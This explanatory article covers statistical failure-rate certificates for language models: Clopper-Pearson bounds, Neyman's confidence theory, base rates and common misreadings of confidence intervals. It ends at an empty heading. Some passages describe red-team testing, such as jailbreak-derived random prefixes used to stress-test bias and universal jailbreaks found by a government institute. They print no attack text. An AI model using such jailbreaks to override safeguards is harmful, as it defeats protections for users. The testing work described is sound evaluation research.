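# What a 95 percent confidence level in AI failure-rate certificates does and does not mean

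## What is a failure-rate certificate, and how is its 95 percent bound computed?

A failure-rate certificate is a claim, computed from test results, that a language model fails on less than a given share of prompts, at a given confidence level. A typical one is "failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence". A tester who wants to show that a model is bad can also certify that the rate is above some figure. The tester decides what counts as a failure, such as a biased answer, usable instructions for a weapon, or an invented court case.

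Every certificate refers to a prompt distribution, the random process the tester uses to draw test prompts. The model's failure rate on that distribution, p, is the probability that its answer to a newly drawn prompt counts as a failure. This rate is fixed but unknown, so the tester computes a bound on it from the number of failures, k, among n answers. The procedure is designed to give a true bound in at least a certain share of repeated uses, and that share is the confidence level.

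The conversion is much older than language models. Clopper and Pearson (1934) worked it out in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* for any random sample in which some individuals have a given trait, and supplied charts for reading off the limits and planning the sample size. Doctors and reliability engineers have long faced the same problem, often when the event they fear has not happened yet.

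### Why testers sample

A buyer might prefer a proof that the model never fails, but there are far too many prompts to check them all. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 10^10,000 possible prompts for a model that reads roughly 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Some programs can mathematically prove properties of smaller neural networks, but they need access to the network's internals and become less precise as networks grow, until their results are inconclusive.

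Proving that a model never gives a harmful answer is usually impossible anyway, because the claim is usually false. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, testers found one in every system they examined, although for some models the search was taking experts longer than before. Even without an attacker, a model picks each token partly at random. As Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, a well-trained model's probability of giving a harmful answer is therefore rarely exactly zero, though it is very small.

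If some failing prompt nearly always exists, finding one gives a buyer little information about how often the model will fail in use. A tester can estimate that rate from a random sample, and needs no access to the model beyond sending prompts and reading answers.

### From prompts to a certificate: LLMCert-B

Chaudhary and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, Amazon and Oracle Health, built LLMCert-B, a framework that carries out the whole procedure. It tests for counterfactual bias, which occurs when a model treats people differently because the demographic group in the prompt changes and nothing else does. Each trial therefore uses a small set of prompts. In the main experiments the set is a pair, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession, worded once for a man and once for a woman.

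The tester first has to define the distribution. LLMCert-B keeps the pair of prompts fixed and puts a random prefix in front of both. In the simplest version, the prefix is 100 tokens of gibberish. In the "mixture" version, a program starts from a well-known jailbreak. At every break between its instructions, the program inserts each instruction from a second jailbreak with probability 20 percent. It then swaps each token for a random one with probability 1 percent. A third version adds noise to the jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, so it works only on models whose internals are open. These methods can produce too many prefixes to list, but a program can draw as many samples as the tester likes.

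For one certificate, the program draws 50 prefixes independently, attaches each to both prompts and collects the model's answers. The model samples its answers randomly, so p averages over the randomness in both the prefix and the answer. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their p measures only how often the model gives a harmful answer to that one prompt.

Next a judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, labels the answers. For the sentences about professions, LLMCert-B uses a classifier that scores how each answer portrays its subject. It flags a pair of answers if their scores differ by more than a threshold or if either score exceeds that threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues compared this judge with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 490 pairs, and the two agreed in 76 percent of cases. The annotators agreed with 93 percent of the judge's flags,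 but the judge caught only half of the pairs they called biased. The failure rate in such a certificate is therefore the rate at which this judge flags pairs, and according to the researchers, a perfect judge would find more bias.

The last step is to count the flagged pairs among the 50 and compute the bounds, here at 95 percent confidence. A certificate takes a minute or two if the model responds at a reasonable speed. LLMCert-B reports an interval for the probability of an *unbiased* response, and subtracting both ends from 1 gives an interval for the failure rate.

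Chaudhary and colleagues issued one certificate for each of 250 sentences and averaged the bounds. For GPT-4 with mixture prefixes, the average bounds on the probability of an unbiased answer were 0.80 and 0.96, which corresponds to a failure rate between 4 and 20 percent. The same model gave unbiased answers 99.8 percent of the time with no prefix and 99.9 percent of the time with the unmodified jailbreak. A certificate has to name its prompt distribution because the failure rate can vary this much with the way the model is prompted.

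Many other entries in the results are 0.93 to 1.0, including the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with gibberish prefixes. Fifty trials without a failure give this interval, so a failure rate of 7 percent is still consistent with those trials.

### The Clopper-Pearson upper bound

To see where such figures come from, take a candidate value of p and ask how likely the test result would be if that value were the true one. When n independent trials each fail with probability p, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k or fewer is

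Pr(X ≤ k) = (1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. This probability shrinks as p grows, since a model that fails more often is less likely to get through the test with so few failures. The one-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, a result as good as the observed one would turn up less than one time in twenty, and the bound excludes those rates.

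For most values of k the equation has no simple formula as its solution, but any spreadsheet can compute the bound, which is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes Clopper-Pearson as by far the most widely used exact interval and adds that some regulators insist on exact intervals. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a language model answer only the questions it is likely to get right, also uses the one-sided bound, to cap the error rate among the answers it gives.

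The more familiar formula from introductory courses takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors. It doesn't work when a test finds no failures, which is when safety testers need it most. The observed rate and the estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. A larger sample does not solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with a true rate of 0.5 percent and 592 trials, the textbook 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 79 percent of the time.

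### No failures in 299 prompts

With k = 0 the long sum above shrinks to its first term. The bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had the side effect being studied.

Suppose a tester draws 299 prompts independently from some distribution and sends them to a model, and the judge passes all 299 answers. The 299th root of 0.05 is 0.99003, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.99003, or about 0.997 percent. The tester can certify with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

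If the model's true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, each answer would pass with probability 0.99, and all 299 would pass with probability 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. With 298 prompts, that probability would be 5.004 percent, and the bound would be slightly above 1 percent. So 299 is the smallest number of prompts that can support a 1 percent bound at 95 percent confidence when there are no failures.

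Carter and Woolson rearrange the formula in the same way to plan a study. They divide the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 1 minus the target rate, and round up. For a target of 1 percent, this gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Their own example tests whether an added treatment keeps the rate of hearing loss from a cancer drug below 31 percent. At 90 percent confidence, seven patients with no hearing loss are enough.

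One failed answer among the 299 raises the bound to 1.58 percent, and two raise it to 2.09 percent. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still get a bound below 1 percent has to plan for 473 prompts.

When a test finds no failures and n is large, the upper bound is about 3/n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), which is very nearly 1 − 2.996/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety staff use it to cap the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says regulators require it for that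 purpose. The rule always gives a bound slightly above the exact one. For 299 prompts it gives 1.003 percent, so anyone using it to plan for a 1 percent bound would test 300 prompts, one more than necessary.

The rule exists to keep people from reading "none observed" as "none possible". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic warning against this to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and finds the same difficulty in reliability engineering and safety certification, where zero failures are common. After a test with no failures, the most natural estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is useless to anyone who has to guard against the failure.

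### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The 0.997 percent bound is one-sided. It sets an upper limit on the failure rate and leaves the lower limit at zero, so the whole 5 percent allowance for error applies to the upper limit. A two-sided 95 percent interval splits the 5 percent equally between an upper and a lower limit. Brown and colleagues give the upper limit as the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability 2.5 percent, and the lower limit as the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability.

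With no failures, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use for harmful answers. For 299 clean answers, it is about 1.23 percent. Those answers support "below 1 percent" in a one-sided certificate but not in a two-sided one, which would need 368 clean answers. The table gives both bounds and the rule of three for failure-free tests of several sizes.

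| Prompts, no failures | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 6.00% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 3.62% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 1.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.368% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1000% | 0.123% |

One-sided and two-sided 95 percent bounds are both valid, but authors do not always specify which they mean. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is a one-sided 97.5 percent bound. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval without mentioning sides, although 3/n matches only the one-sided bound. The two-sided upper limit would be about 3.7/n.

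Only the upper bound on the failure rate matters for a claim that a model is safe enough. A two-sided interval splits the 5 percent chance of error between two bounds, so after a test with no failures, half of it is wasted on a lower bound of zero. The lower bound is useful when the model does badly. With mixture prefixes on the sentences about professions, LLMCert-B put the probability that Mistral 7B, a small open model, answers without bias between 0.22 and 0.42 on average. Its failure rate was therefore between 58 and 78 percent, and the lower bound of 58 percent is the strong evidence against the model.

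### What the calculation assumes

The formula takes in only k and n. Anyone who types in 0 and 299 gets 0.997 percent, however the test was run, so the conditions that give the number its meaning have to come from the tester's conduct. The calculation uses four of them:

- The tester fixed n in advance. The exponent in (1 − p)^299 was 299 before the first answer came back. In the published form of LLMCert-B the user sets the number of samples, which was 50 in the main experiments, whereas its first version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), went on sampling until a bound crossed a threshold.
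- Every prompt is an independent draw from one and the same distribution. Only then can the tester multiply 299 equal factors of 1 − p. LLMCert-B accepts any distribution at all, provided that its sampler meets this condition.
- The model stays unchanged from the first prompt to the last, and it is the model that the certificate names. Its settings count as part of it. Nazeri and colleagues sent one prompt repeatedly to one model at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random its word choice is), and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The judge has to stay the same as well, since p is defined by its verdicts.
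- The tester carries out one certification run, meaning one complete test of one model version that could end in a certificate, and reports its result whatever it turns out to be. The 5 percent in the equation is the allowance for error in a single run.

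## What does the 95 percent guarantee?

The 95 percent is a property of the testing procedure, and it applies before the tester draws any prompts. The model and its failure rate p are fixed, but the sample of prompts and answers is random, so the number of failures and the bound calculated from it are random too.

Coverage is the probability that the bound will turn out to be at least p. If U(X) is the bound that the tester computes from X failures, the coverage at failure rate p is

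C(p) = Pr_p(U(X) ≥ p),

where the subscript means that p is the true rate in the calculation. A procedure has a confidence level of 95 percent if C(p) is at least 0.95 for every p from 0 to 1. It has to be every p because the tester doesn't know the true one. If a procedure had 95 percent coverage at some failure rates and 80 percent at others, nobody could tell which figure applied to the model on the bench.

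The Clopper-Pearson bound meets this condition by construction. U(k) is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures have a probability of exactly 5 percent, and that probability falls as the rate rises. The bound is therefore below the true rate only if k or fewer failures had less than a 5 percent chance at the true rate. Let k\* be the largest such count. The tester gets a false bound exactly when the test produces k\* or fewer failures, which has a probability below 5 percent. If the true rate is so low that even a test with no failures has a probability of 5 percent or more, there is no such count and no result can lead to a false bound.

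### Neyman's theory

Three years after Clopper and Pearson's paper, the statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the general theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He had noticed that statisticians rarely published an estimate without a plus-or-minus figure, and took this to mean that they wanted two limits with the true value between them. He asked what could justify saying that the true value lies between two such limits.

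Neyman would not require that, given the data, the true value have a 99 percent probability of lying between the limits, because the true value is a constant. His example was the thousandth decimal of pi. The digit, now known to be 9, was unknown at the time but not random, so the probability that it was a 5 could only be zero or one. He took the same view of the average income of Londoners in 1935, and the same reasoning applies to a model's failure rate on a given prompt distribution.

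The limits, however, are random until the data are in. Neyman therefore asked for formulas whose limits would enclose the true value with a set probability, such as 99 percent, whatever the true value might be. The statistician carries out the experiment, computes the limits, and states that the true value lies between them. In the long run, about 99 percent of such statements will be right. Neyman stressed that this holds even if the problems are all different. A tester can therefore issue 95 percent certificates for a thousand models, with different prompt distributions and sample sizes, and still expect at least 95 percent of the bounds to be true.

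The paper also covers one-sided limits. In one of Neyman's examples, a consumer wants an upper limit on the percentage of defective items in a batch of manufactured goods, which is very close to what the buyer of a language model wants.

Neyman then took a case in which the statistician has drawn the sample and computed limits of 1 and 2. He asked whether there is now a 99 percent probability that the true value lies between them. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote, since the true value either lies there or it doesn't.

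He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance. However the gambler bets, the organiser has the same probability of winning. The bet stands for the unknown true value, and the organiser wins when the statistician's statement is correct. The organiser knows roughly how often he will win over many games, but he can't tell how the gambler has bet from seeing the roulette ball stop at number 1.

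Whichever model a developer submits for certification, the test has at least a 95 percent probability of producing a true bound on the model's failure rate. This holds even if the developer picks a model whose failure rate makes a false bound most likely, as long as the developer chooses the model before the tester draws the prompts.

In a 1941 article, which he reprinted in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952), Neyman explained how to use the computed limits even though they carry no probability. We "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies between them, but we do not "conclude" or "believe" that it does. Similarly, people who buy accident insurance before a holiday act against their firm belief that they will not have an accident. Without that belief, they would probably stay at home. Neyman called this inductive behaviour.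 He later explained, in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), that he had meant the term as a contrast to the "inductive reasoning" of his rival R. A. Fisher.

On this view, a certificate is the result of applying a rule, such as "treat the model as failing less than 1 percent of the time if it gives 299 answers without a failure". The argument for the rule is that people who follow it seldom reach a false conclusion.

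When Neyman presented an early version of his theory of confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley said he was not sure that the "confidence" was not a "confidence trick". Bowley wanted to know the chance that the true value lay within the limits calculated from a particular sample, and he did not think the theory supplied it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) quote the exchange in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. They agree that the theory does not supply that chance, but they think the critics misunderstood Neyman's aim, which was to control the rate of errors.

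### Why coverage is often above 95 percent

Neyman's 1937 definition required the coverage to equal the stated level exactly. This is usually impossible for a count of failures, because the count is a whole number, so 299 prompts can produce only 300 different bounds. In his 1941 article, Neyman allowed for such cases by requiring coverage "at least equal" to the stated level, as the modern definition does.

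In the running example, the smallest possible bound is 0.997 percent. If the model's true failure rate is no higher than that, every possible result gives a true bound, so the coverage is 100 percent. Just above 0.997 percent, a test with no failures gives a false bound. Such a test has a probability of almost 5 percent, so the coverage drops to 95 percent. The coverage then rises with the true failure rate, because a test with no failures becomes less likely, and it reaches 98.9 percent at a true rate of 1.5 percent. Just above 1.58 percent, the bound for a test with one failure, that result also gives a false bound, and the coverage drops back to 95 percent. This pattern repeats at higher rates.

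The error-free range is wider for smaller samples. A test of 50 prompts can never give a false one-sided bound for a model that fails up to 5.82 percent of the time, because that is the smallest bound the test can produce.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on coverage that never falls below the stated level. They prefer shorter intervals, such as Edwin Wilson's from 1927, whose coverage is close to 95 percent on average but lower at some failure rates. The one-sided Wilson bound for 299 clean answers is 0.897 percent, a tenth lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.9 percent, just above the Wilson bound, gives 299 clean answers 6.7 percent of the time, so coverage at that rate is only 93.3 percent.

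That trade is reasonable for many scientific uses but harder to defend in a safety certificate. Brown and colleagues average the coverage over all rates from 0 to 100 percent, while a tester who hopes to certify a failure rate below 1 percent cares about only a tiny part of that range. A developer could also submit a model whose failure rate falls in one of the dips in coverage.

### How often bad and good models pass

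If the tester certifies "below 1 percent" only when all 299 answers are clean, a model with failure rate p receives the certificate with probability (1 − p)^299. The table shows this probability for several failure rates, both for this test and for two larger tests that allow some failures and still support a bound below 1 percent.

| True failure rate | 299 prompts, no failures | 473 prompts, at most 1 failure | 1,000 prompts, at most 4 failures |
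|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.075% | 0.0015% |

A false certification here means certifying a model that fails at least 1 percent of the time. With 299 prompts, the probability of a false certification is at most 4.95 percent, and it reaches that maximum only if the model fails exactly 1 percent of the time. A model that fails 2 percent of the time would pass about once in 420 tests, and one that fails 5 percent of the time would pass about once in 4.6 million.

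This cap holds however common bad models are. If 1,000 models with failure rates of 1 percent or more are each tested once, on average at most 50 will pass, whether they are the only models tested or a million good ones are tested too. A regulator could therefore adopt the rule without knowing what developers will submit. However, the cap on the share of bad models that pass does not limit the share of passing models that are bad.

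This protection also denies the certificate to many models whose failure rates are below 1 percent. A model that fails 0.5 percent of the time fails to earn the certificate in 78 percent of tests. Even at 0.1 percent, a tenth of the certified figure, it does so in about one test out of four. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.23 percent. To pass 95 percent of the time, it can fail on only about one prompt in 5,800. Failing to earn the certificate is therefore weak evidence that a model's failure rate is above 1 percent.

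This imbalance is deliberate. Neyman explained in 1977 that he and Egon Pearson (the Pearson of Clopper-Pearson) built their theory of testing on the idea that one of the two possible errors usually matters more. The user decides which error that is and sets a limit on its probability. The user then looks for the test that makes the other error as rare as possible while staying within that limit. In a safety certificate, the more serious error is certifying a bad model, and the limit is 5 percent.

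With 299 prompts, the tester can't make the test easier for good models to pass, because allowing even one failure would break the limit. A larger test makes this possible. With 1,000 prompts and up to four failures allowed, a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate almost always passes, although one with a 0.5 percent rate still fails the test more often than not. The tester has to choose among these rules before seeing any answers. Neyman credited that requirement to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who insisted on it early in the twentieth century.

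The 5 percent covers only sampling error, the risk that the random draw happens not to include the model's failures. If the judge misses half of all failures, a bound of 0.997 percent on the rate it flags implies a bound of about 2 percent on the real rate. Rodrigues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, corrects for this by measuring the judge's errors on a small set of human-labelled answers and adjusting the pass mark. The bound also does not apply to prompts unlike those drawn. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that check other models' answers, requires a new calculation whenever deployment changes the distribution.

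### A bound with no confidence level

A tester who can calculate a probability directly has no sampling error to allow for. Nazeri and colleagues do this for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and adding the probabilities of all the harmful ones would give the exact value of p for that prompt. The tree is far too large to search completely, so the researchers search part of it and add the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total cannot be more than p, because any harmful answers they miss could only add to it.

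To find harmful answers quickly, the search uses a comparison of the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It explores branches that are fairly probable and whose activity resembles that of the harmful answers. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is smaller, but it is still true. Under the paper's definition, an answer that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues, so the search can stop there and add the probability of the whole branch at once.

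In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of a bomb. At a temperature of 1.0 and with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. With the same limit, the search showed that this probability was at least 0.00004 percent, or about one in 2.4 million. This lower bound needs no confidence level because an unlucky sample could not have made it false.

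But a safety certificate needs an upper bound, and the harmful answers already found place no limit on those the search has not reached. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that the method can show a model to be unsafe but never safe. Their program computes both lower and upper bounds by also tracking the acceptable answers it has found and the probability it has not yet resolved. For the upper bound on harm, it has to count all the unresolved probability as harmful.

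Suppose a search has confirmed harmless answers with a total probability of 60 percent and harmful ones with a total of 0.001 percent. The probability of harm could then be anything from 0.001 to 40 percent. To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the search would have to confirm harmless answers with a total probability of 99 percent. This takes a great deal of computation when answers are long, because the probability is spread over an enormous number of them. The search also cannot stop partway through an answer that looks harmless, because the answer may still turn harmful later.

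Both methods work on one prompt at a time. To make a claim about a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts from it at random and compute bounds for each. They call a prompt risky if the model's probability of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. Across five open models and three kinds of violation, they found that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in their distribution were risky. That figure again comes with 95 percent confidence because they sampled the prompts.

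## Is there a 95 percent chance that the certified model is below the bound?

A buyer who reads "failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence" will probably take it to mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this model fails on less than 1 percent of prompts. The test does not support that reading. If "pass" stands for 299 clean answers and the vertical bar for "given that", the calculation behind the certificate shows that

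Pr(pass | p ≥ 1%) ≤ 4.95%,

but the buyer has drawn a conclusion about

Pr(p ≥ 1% | pass).

The first expression is the probability that a bad model passes, and the second is the probability that a passing model is bad. They are easy to confuse because both count the models that are bad and pass. The first counts them as a share of all bad models and the second as a share of all passing models, and those two groups can differ greatly in size.

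A model's failure rate is fixed, so on Neyman's view the probability that any single passing model is bad can only be zero or one. The probability is more useful when the model comes from a known pool of candidates, because it is then the share of passing models in that pool that are bad.

### One thousand candidate models

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models. Of these, 950 fail on exactly 1 percent of prompts, so a certificate of "below 1 percent" would be false for them. The other 50 fail on 0.1 percent. Each model takes the 299-prompt test once and receives a certificate if all its answers are clean.

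Each bad model has a 4.95 percent chance of passing, so about 47 of the 950 pass. Each good model has a 74 percent chance, so about 37 of the 50 pass. The tester issues about 84 certificates, and 56 percent of them are false. A buyer who picks a certified model at random has a 44 percent chance of getting one that fails less than 1 percent of the time.

If the proportions are reversed, with 50 bad models and 950 good ones, then on average 2.5 bad models and 704 good ones pass, and only about 0.35 percent of the certificates are false. The tester used the same number of prompts, the same formula and the same 95 percent confidence level in both cases, and the certificates are identical.

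| Bad models among 1,000 | False certificates | True certificates | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 741 | 0% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 704 | 0.35% |
| 500 | 25 | 371 | 6.3% |
| 950 | 47 | 37 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The 5 percent limits false certificates as a share of all *tests*, not of issued certificates. In the table, the first pool has 47 false certificates in 1,000 tests and the second has 2.5, so both stay within the limit. But most candidates in the first pool are bad, so few pass, and the 47 errors make up more than half of the certificates issued. The milder misreading, that 5 percent of issued certificates are wrong, would be true in this example only if about 44 percent of the candidates happened to be bad.

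Neyman's guarantee that at least 95 percent of the bounds will be true also holds in both pools, if the tester computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for every model, including those that failed on some prompts. A bad model with one failure gets a bound of 1.58 percent, which is true. In the first pool, about 953 of the 1,000 bounds are true, and all 47 false ones belong to models with no failures. Only models with no failures receive certificates, so a buyer who sees only the certificates sees all the false bounds and few of the true ones.

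The example is deliberately harsh because it puts the bad models at the threshold, where they are most likely to pass. If the 950 bad models failed on 2 percent of prompts, only about two of them would pass, and about 6 percent of the certificates would be false. The share of false certificates therefore depends on both how many models are bad and how bad they are.

### The fundamental confidence fallacy

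Morey and colleagues call the general form of this mistake the "fundamental confidence fallacy". The fallacy is to infer that if a procedure produces intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time, any particular interval contains it with 95 percent probability. They object that this takes a probability from before the data came in and applies it afterwards, when the analyst knows more.

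Their simplest counterexample uses two independent measurements from a continuous population whose mean is unknown. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the interval includes every real number. Otherwise, it is empty. The first measurement is larger half of the time, so this is a valid 50 percent confidence procedure. But nobody who has seen the measurements would give the interval a 50 percent chance of containing the mean, because they would know for certain whether it does.

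No one would use that procedure, so Morey and colleagues also take a more realistic case from the statistical literature. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. Two air bubbles rise independently, each equally likely to come from any point along the hull. The rescuers must use the bubbles to work out where the hatch is.

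One of the statisticians on board suggests using the stretch between the two bubbles as the interval. The hatch lies in that stretch if one bubble comes from the front half of the vessel and the other from the back half. This happens half the time, so the stretch is a 50 percent confidence interval.

Suppose the bubbles surface at 0.5 and 9.5 metres on the rescuers' scale. They must have come from near opposite ends of the vessel, so the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The 50 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5 metres and is certain to contain the hatch. If the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 metres instead, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres, but the interval is only half a metre long. When the bubbles are that close together, such intervals contain the hatch only about 5 percent of the time.

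The fallacy also leads to contradictions when two valid procedures give different intervals for the same data. For example, the 299 clean answers give a one-sided 95 percent bound of 0.997 percent and a two-sided 95 percent interval from 0 to 1.23 percent. If the failure rate had a 95 percent probability of being below 0.997 percent and also a 95 percent probability of being below 1.23 percent, it would have no chance of lying between the two, a conclusion that 299 clean answers cannot support.

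In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) trace such contradictions to the reference class problem. Adapting an example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, they ask how likely Jane, an African-American woman, is to die of cancer. The rates among women, African-Americans and African-American women all differ, and Jane belongs to all three groups. A certificate from the first pool of models has the same problem. It is one of 1,000 bounds, of which 95 percent are true, and also one of 84 certificates, of which 44 percent are true.

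The researchers show that the problem affects one of the most common intervals in science, Student's *t* interval for a mean. In their example, ten measurements with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21 give a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose the analyst then learns that the population's standard deviation is 0.15. The sample's standard deviation is 1.4 times that, and 99.8 percent of the intervals from such samples contain the true mean. Even without that information, wide *t* intervals contain the mean more than 95 percent of the time and narrow ones less. The researchers also replace the word "probability" with a nonsense word, "bunky". The same interval is still both 95 percent bunky and 99.8 percent bunky, so the problem does not come from the meaning of "probability".

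The submarine example shows that coverage alone cannot justify a probability for the interval in hand. The rescuers can judge how far to trust their interval from the distance between the bubbles alone, but a test with no failures gives the buyer no such clue. The bound is true if the failure rate is at most 0.997 percent, and the buyer doesn't know whether it is. The closest equivalent to widely spaced bubbles is a test in which all 299 answers fail. The upper bound is then 100 percent, which is certain to be true even though its stated confidence level is 95 percent.

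### How researchers read confidence intervals

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of how common such misreadings are among 120 psychology researchers, 442 first-year psychology students and 34 master's students. The first-years had not yet studied statistical inference. Everyone read about a fictitious professor who reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements true or false. The instructions explained that "false" meant a statement did not follow from the professor's result, and that all, several or none of the statements might be correct.

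Hoekstra and colleagues regarded all six as false. The table shows how many people in each group accepted each one.

| Statement, in shortened form | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The mean is 0 with a probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
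| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, it is between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, first-years accepted 3.51 of the six statements, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only three researchers rejected all six. People who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better. Fifty-nine percent of the researchers accepted the fourth statement, which is the misreading of the certificate.

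The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that some of the statements are true if "probability" has one of its other common meanings. They argued that a person who is "95 percent confident" in an interval may mean only that it comes from a collection of statements known to be 95 percent accurate, and that there is no other basis for judging it. They also pointed to textbooks by well-known statisticians that use this wording.

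Morey and colleagues replied that there often is another basis, as the *t* interval shows, and that one of those textbooks dropped the wording in a later edition and now warns against it. They also re-examined the answers of the 151 master's students and researchers. Anyone who understood the statements as Miller and Ulrich suggested should have accepted the first five and rejected the sixth, but only seven people did. Any mean between 0.1 and 0.4 is above 0, so anyone who accepts the fourth statement must also accept the first, whatever "probability" means. Only 51 percent of those who accepted the fourth did so. This is good evidence that many were confused, but it does not show that they all had the same misreading.

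Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana criticised the design of the survey. Everyone had to answer every question and no statement was correct, so any guess of "true" counted as a misinterpretation, even from first-years who had never heard of confidence intervals. The researchers also considered several of the statements ambiguous. They repeated the survey with first-year and master's students in Madrid and added two statements that they regarded as correct. The first-years accepted the added and original statements equally often, which suggests that they were guessing. The master's students accepted the added statements more often, but they still accepted many of the original six.

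Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Improving the interpretation of confidence and credible intervals*, replied that the replication had produced "very similar results" and supported their own conclusion. But the two sides disagreed about whether one of the two added statements was correct. It was that the claim "the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4" is true with probability 0.95. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana defended this by treating the claim as a random draw from a population of claims, 95 percent of which are true. Morey and his co-authors consider this the fundamental confidence fallacy. The replication weakens the evidence from the first-years, but it cannot show how many trained people are wrong until the two sides agree on the right answer.

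Textbooks may be partly to blame. Hoekstra and colleagues checked 23 introductory statistics books, mostly ones that Dutch universities or publishers listed as common course texts. They found at least one fallacy about confidence intervals in 21 of the books, the fundamental confidence fallacy in 14, and a correct definition in only four.

Wider evidence supports this. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods. People in all these groups misunderstood statistical results, and many treated a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Some of the studies had unclear questions, no correct option, or a wrong answer marked as right, so the exact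 percentages are less reliable than the general finding. None of these surveys asked about AI certificates, but there is little reason to expect buyers of language models to do better than people with statistical training.

### The case for the everyday reading

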